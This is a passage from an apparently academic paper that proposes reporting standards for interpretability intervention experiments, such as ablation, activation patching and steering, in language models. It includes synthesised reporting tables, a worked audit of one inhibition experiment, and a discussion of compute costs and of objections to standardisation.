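On this measure, counterfactual prompts did better than means in all 11 combinations of model and task. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits for performing well instead of for matching the model, they did better in nine of the 11. Some of this lead may arise because the same kind of replacement is used both to find the circuit and to test it. In the models with known circuits, counterfactual prompts do slightly worse than the alternatives. A high MIB score is therefore evidence that a method finds the circuit that matters under counterfactual replacement, and the ranking of methods might change if the test used means instead.

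Other tools leave the choice to the researcher. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests whether an estimate of a mechanism supports an intervention the researcher has declared. AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' software library, supports zero, mean and resample ablation.

### A reporting record

None of these proposals covers every choice that has changed a result. The record below is a synthesis of the proposals and of the experiments in earlier sections, not a published standard. It adds to the six-part description:

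| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact value or coefficient, with its sign, its unit and the point in the computation where it applies | A coefficient of 5 can be a slight change or can swamp the residual stream, depending on the unit. |
| The reference distribution and the number of inputs drawn from it | These determine what a mean preserves, and the IOI circuit's score rose with the number of prompts averaged. |
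| Results at several strengths, including some between no change and full removal | A single strength can't show whether an effect is proportional, levels off or appears only outside the natural range. |
| How the researcher chose the strength and the layers, and on which data | The best of many settings looks better than it is unless the researcher measures it again on new data. |
| A second replacement value | In one Gemma experiment, switching from zeros to means changed which head had the largest effect. |
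| Matched controls | A large enough disturbance can change an answer whatever its direction. |
| Both noising and denoising | The head L9H9 ranks twelfth by noising and first by denoising. |
| The spread across prompts | An average can hide prompts on which the effect disappears or reverses. |
| Side effects on other tasks and on fluency | Damage elsewhere suggests that the intervention disrupts the model in general. |
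| A check for unnatural activity in later layers | An intervention can give the right answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate. |
| Which later components the researcher froze | Freezing attention reversed the apparent role of some features in a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku. |

The sign belongs in the first row because it is easy to get wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched sparse autoencoder directions to known features by similarity, ignoring the sign, so a direction could match a feature but point the opposite way. The first version of the steering code pushed every direction upwards, which was wrong for the reversed ones. The corrected code won't run a steering test unless the user supplies the sign.

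A study need only state plainly how it chose the intervention strength, even if the reason is weak. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sets the steering strength from each feature's peak activation, and describes this as a conventional heuristic that keeps the text readable enough to judge. Readers then know that the strength didn't come from a search for the largest effect.

Sweep results also need careful interpretation. *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, a web page that applies a philosophical theory of causation to ablation, suggests adding noise of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations to a component. It claims that a smooth, steadily rising effect indicates a robust causal relationship, while a threshold suggests a fragile or confounded one. Both inferences are too strong, because error correction can create a threshold for a component that the model does use, and an unused direction can have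 a smooth effect. The page also suggests measuring how much a component's rank varies between replacement values, which is more useful.

Controls can include a direction that the researcher has reason to reject. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes directions associated with a model giving in to a user. As a control, it also removes a candidate direction from a model in which that candidate had failed an earlier test. If removing the failed candidate also changed the behaviour, the method would probably be disturbing the model generally.

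The same study shows how to report the spread when prompts repeat. It ran five conversations per question and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating 100 questions with five conversations each as 500 independent results can make the interval too narrow. If the five conversations on each question always turn out alike, there are only 100 independent results, and the interval is too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

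*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures side effects within a set of features by dividing the change in the target feature by the average change in the others. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average. This measure needs no extra prompts, but it doesn't replace a test on unrelated questions.

### Matching claims to interventions

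How much of the record a study needs depends on what it claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* offers a rough guide: ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs, while steering suggests sufficiency in a context. The table, also a synthesis, separates four claims that papers often run together:

| Claim | Minimum interventions | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It can change the output | One intervention of stated size, compared with equally large control changes at the same tokens | Whether the model ever makes such a change itself |
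| It is necessary | Noising or ablation on clean prompts, with at least two replacement values and a matched control set | Whether it is necessary on other prompts |
| It is sufficient | For a component, denoising on corrupted prompts; for a circuit, ablating everything outside it | Whether other parts would also be sufficient, and whether earlier parts supplied the signal |
| It is what the model normally uses | Noising and denoising with values from natural prompts, later components free to respond, and a check for unnatural later activity, plus evidence that its natural variation predicts the output | Whether another mechanism explains the same results |

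Redundancy can keep an ablation from showing that a component is necessary, even when the model uses it. *Many Are My Names* gives this as a reason to steer features instead of ablating them. Steering is a sensible way to find out what a feature can do, but it supports the first claim in the table, or sufficiency in that context, not necessity. Ablating the whole group of similar features would test necessity.

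Papers differ on how far patching can establish necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues classify patching as evidence about average effects over prompts, and argue that necessity is a claim about a particular input, namely that the output on this prompt would have been different without this component. Such a claim requires specifying what stays fixed.

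Individual causal effects are easier to measure in neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything earlier identical. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher still has to choose which value counts as "without" the component, and whether later components should respond to the change. Once a study states both choices, it can report how removing the component affects the output for each prompt, though only for that version of "without". Repeating the test with a second replacement value shows whether the result depends on the version.

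Huang claims that five heads affect copying more than matched controls do, but doesn't claim that they specialise in copying. Huang chose the heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts, then measured their effects on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. There was only weak evidence that the chosen heads affected copying more than arithmetic by a wider margin than random heads did (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The experiment only zeroed heads, so it supports the first claim in the table but not yet necessity.

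### The record for one inhibition experiment

The acronym experiment of Ameisen and colleagues makes a good test of the record because they describe it in unusual detail. They inhibited groups of features that lead a small research model to the answer "DAG". The entries below cover the description of that experiment, not the rest of their paper:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | M = −1 for each feature in a group, and −5 for one group with a single feature | Complete |
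| Reference distribution | None, because each value is a multiple of the feature's own activation | Not applicable |
| Several strengths | Two strengths for one group; a sweep over layers for the "Analytics" features | Partial |
| How they chose the settings | Strength by what worked; last layer by the largest drop in the answer's logit | Stated, but with no separate data |
| Second replacement value | No result at M = 0 | Missing |
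| Matched controls | No random or unrelated features of equal effect on the stream | Missing |
| Noising and denoising | Inhibition only | Partial |
| Spread across prompts | One prompt | Missing |
| Side effects | Changes in the other groups and in the likely next tokens; nothing on other text | Partial |
| Unnatural later activity | No check | Missing |
| Frozen components | Attention patterns everywhere, and MLP outputs within the chosen layers | Complete |

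Someone with the same model and transcoder could repeat this experiment fairly closely. The missing fields, such as a result at M = 0 and controls with the same choice of layers, would mostly help readers interpret the result.

Ameisen and colleagues present the example as an illustration of a method, and elsewhere in the paper they ablate features on 20 prompts, using different outcome measures. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Getting a result at M = 0 takes one more run per group with the same choice of layers. Measuring the spread across prompts is harder, because the researchers built the diagram for this prompt and grouped its features by hand.

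### Objections to a standard

The most obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Patching one component with one value takes one altered run per prompt. Testing five strengths with each of two replacement values, for the component and ten controls, takes 5 × 2 × 11 = 110 runs. Doing this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take 15,840 runs per prompt, and models with thousands of heads or millions of features would need far more. Steering also requires generating text and judging it.

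Researchers can limit this by using one intervention that takes little compute in the exploratory stage, then completing the record in the confirmatory stage only for the components in their conclusions. Small models also take very little compute to test. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an ordinary CPU, including 1,000 random control sets and 1,000 matched by layer. The controls needed no extra runs because Huang averaged effects already measured for single heads. Averaging misses interactions between heads, so a claim about ablating five heads together would need new runs.

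A second worry is that requiring every study to use the same replacement value would make results look comparable even where the questions differ. For example, replacing activations with zeros tests a different version of the IOI task from replacing them with activations from matched prompts. Some behaviours have no matched prompts, so requiring them everywhere would push research towards tasks with neat templates.

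The record avoids most of this because studies report the value they used but remain free to choose it. But disclosure alone doesn't make two results comparable. If one study uses zeros and another uses matched prompts, readers know only that this choice is one possible reason the numbers differ. Where a shared benchmark exists, a study could report results for both its preferred intervention and the benchmark's. The benchmark's intervention would also provide the second replacement value.

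Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill a required section with boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Their own audits suggest this would be difficult. Two people using the same rules to judge whether abstracts disclosed assumptions agreed on 57% of papers, only modestly better than chance (κ = 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

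Johi and colleagues had a similar problem judging the strength of claims. They gave seven language models the same 186 claims and the same instructions. One model classified 34% of the claims as ones that could be read as stronger than their evidence, while another classified 66% that way. A checklist item such as "does the evidence match the claim?" will therefore produce different answers from different reviewers, and an author can answer yes or no in good faith.

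A request for specific quantities is harder to satisfy with an empty answer. A reviewer can check whether a paper reports settings such as M = −1, 20 prompts and frozen attention, and a later researcher can use them to rerun the experiment. Software can enforce some of this reporting, as the steering code does by requiring a sign. A library could also require users to name a dataset before running a mean ablation, and save the settings with the results. Users could still choose a poor control, but readers would be able to see the choice.

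### A short minimum

A minimum for every intervention study could have five parts:

1. The location, value, sign and unit of the change, with the reference distribution if there is one.
2. How the researcher chose the strength and location, and what stayed frozen.
3. One further value: a second replacement for an ablation, or M = 0 for a negative multiplier, or a much smaller α for steering.
4. An equally large control with the same search over settings.
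5. The result for each prompt, or at least the spread.

The first two parts require no computation, and the fifth requires only that researchers keep results they already have. The third roughly doubles the runs for each component in the conclusions, and the fourth adds as many again for each control. A study needs noising in both directions, group ablation and checks on later layers only if it claims that a component is necessary, sufficient or part of the model's normal computation.
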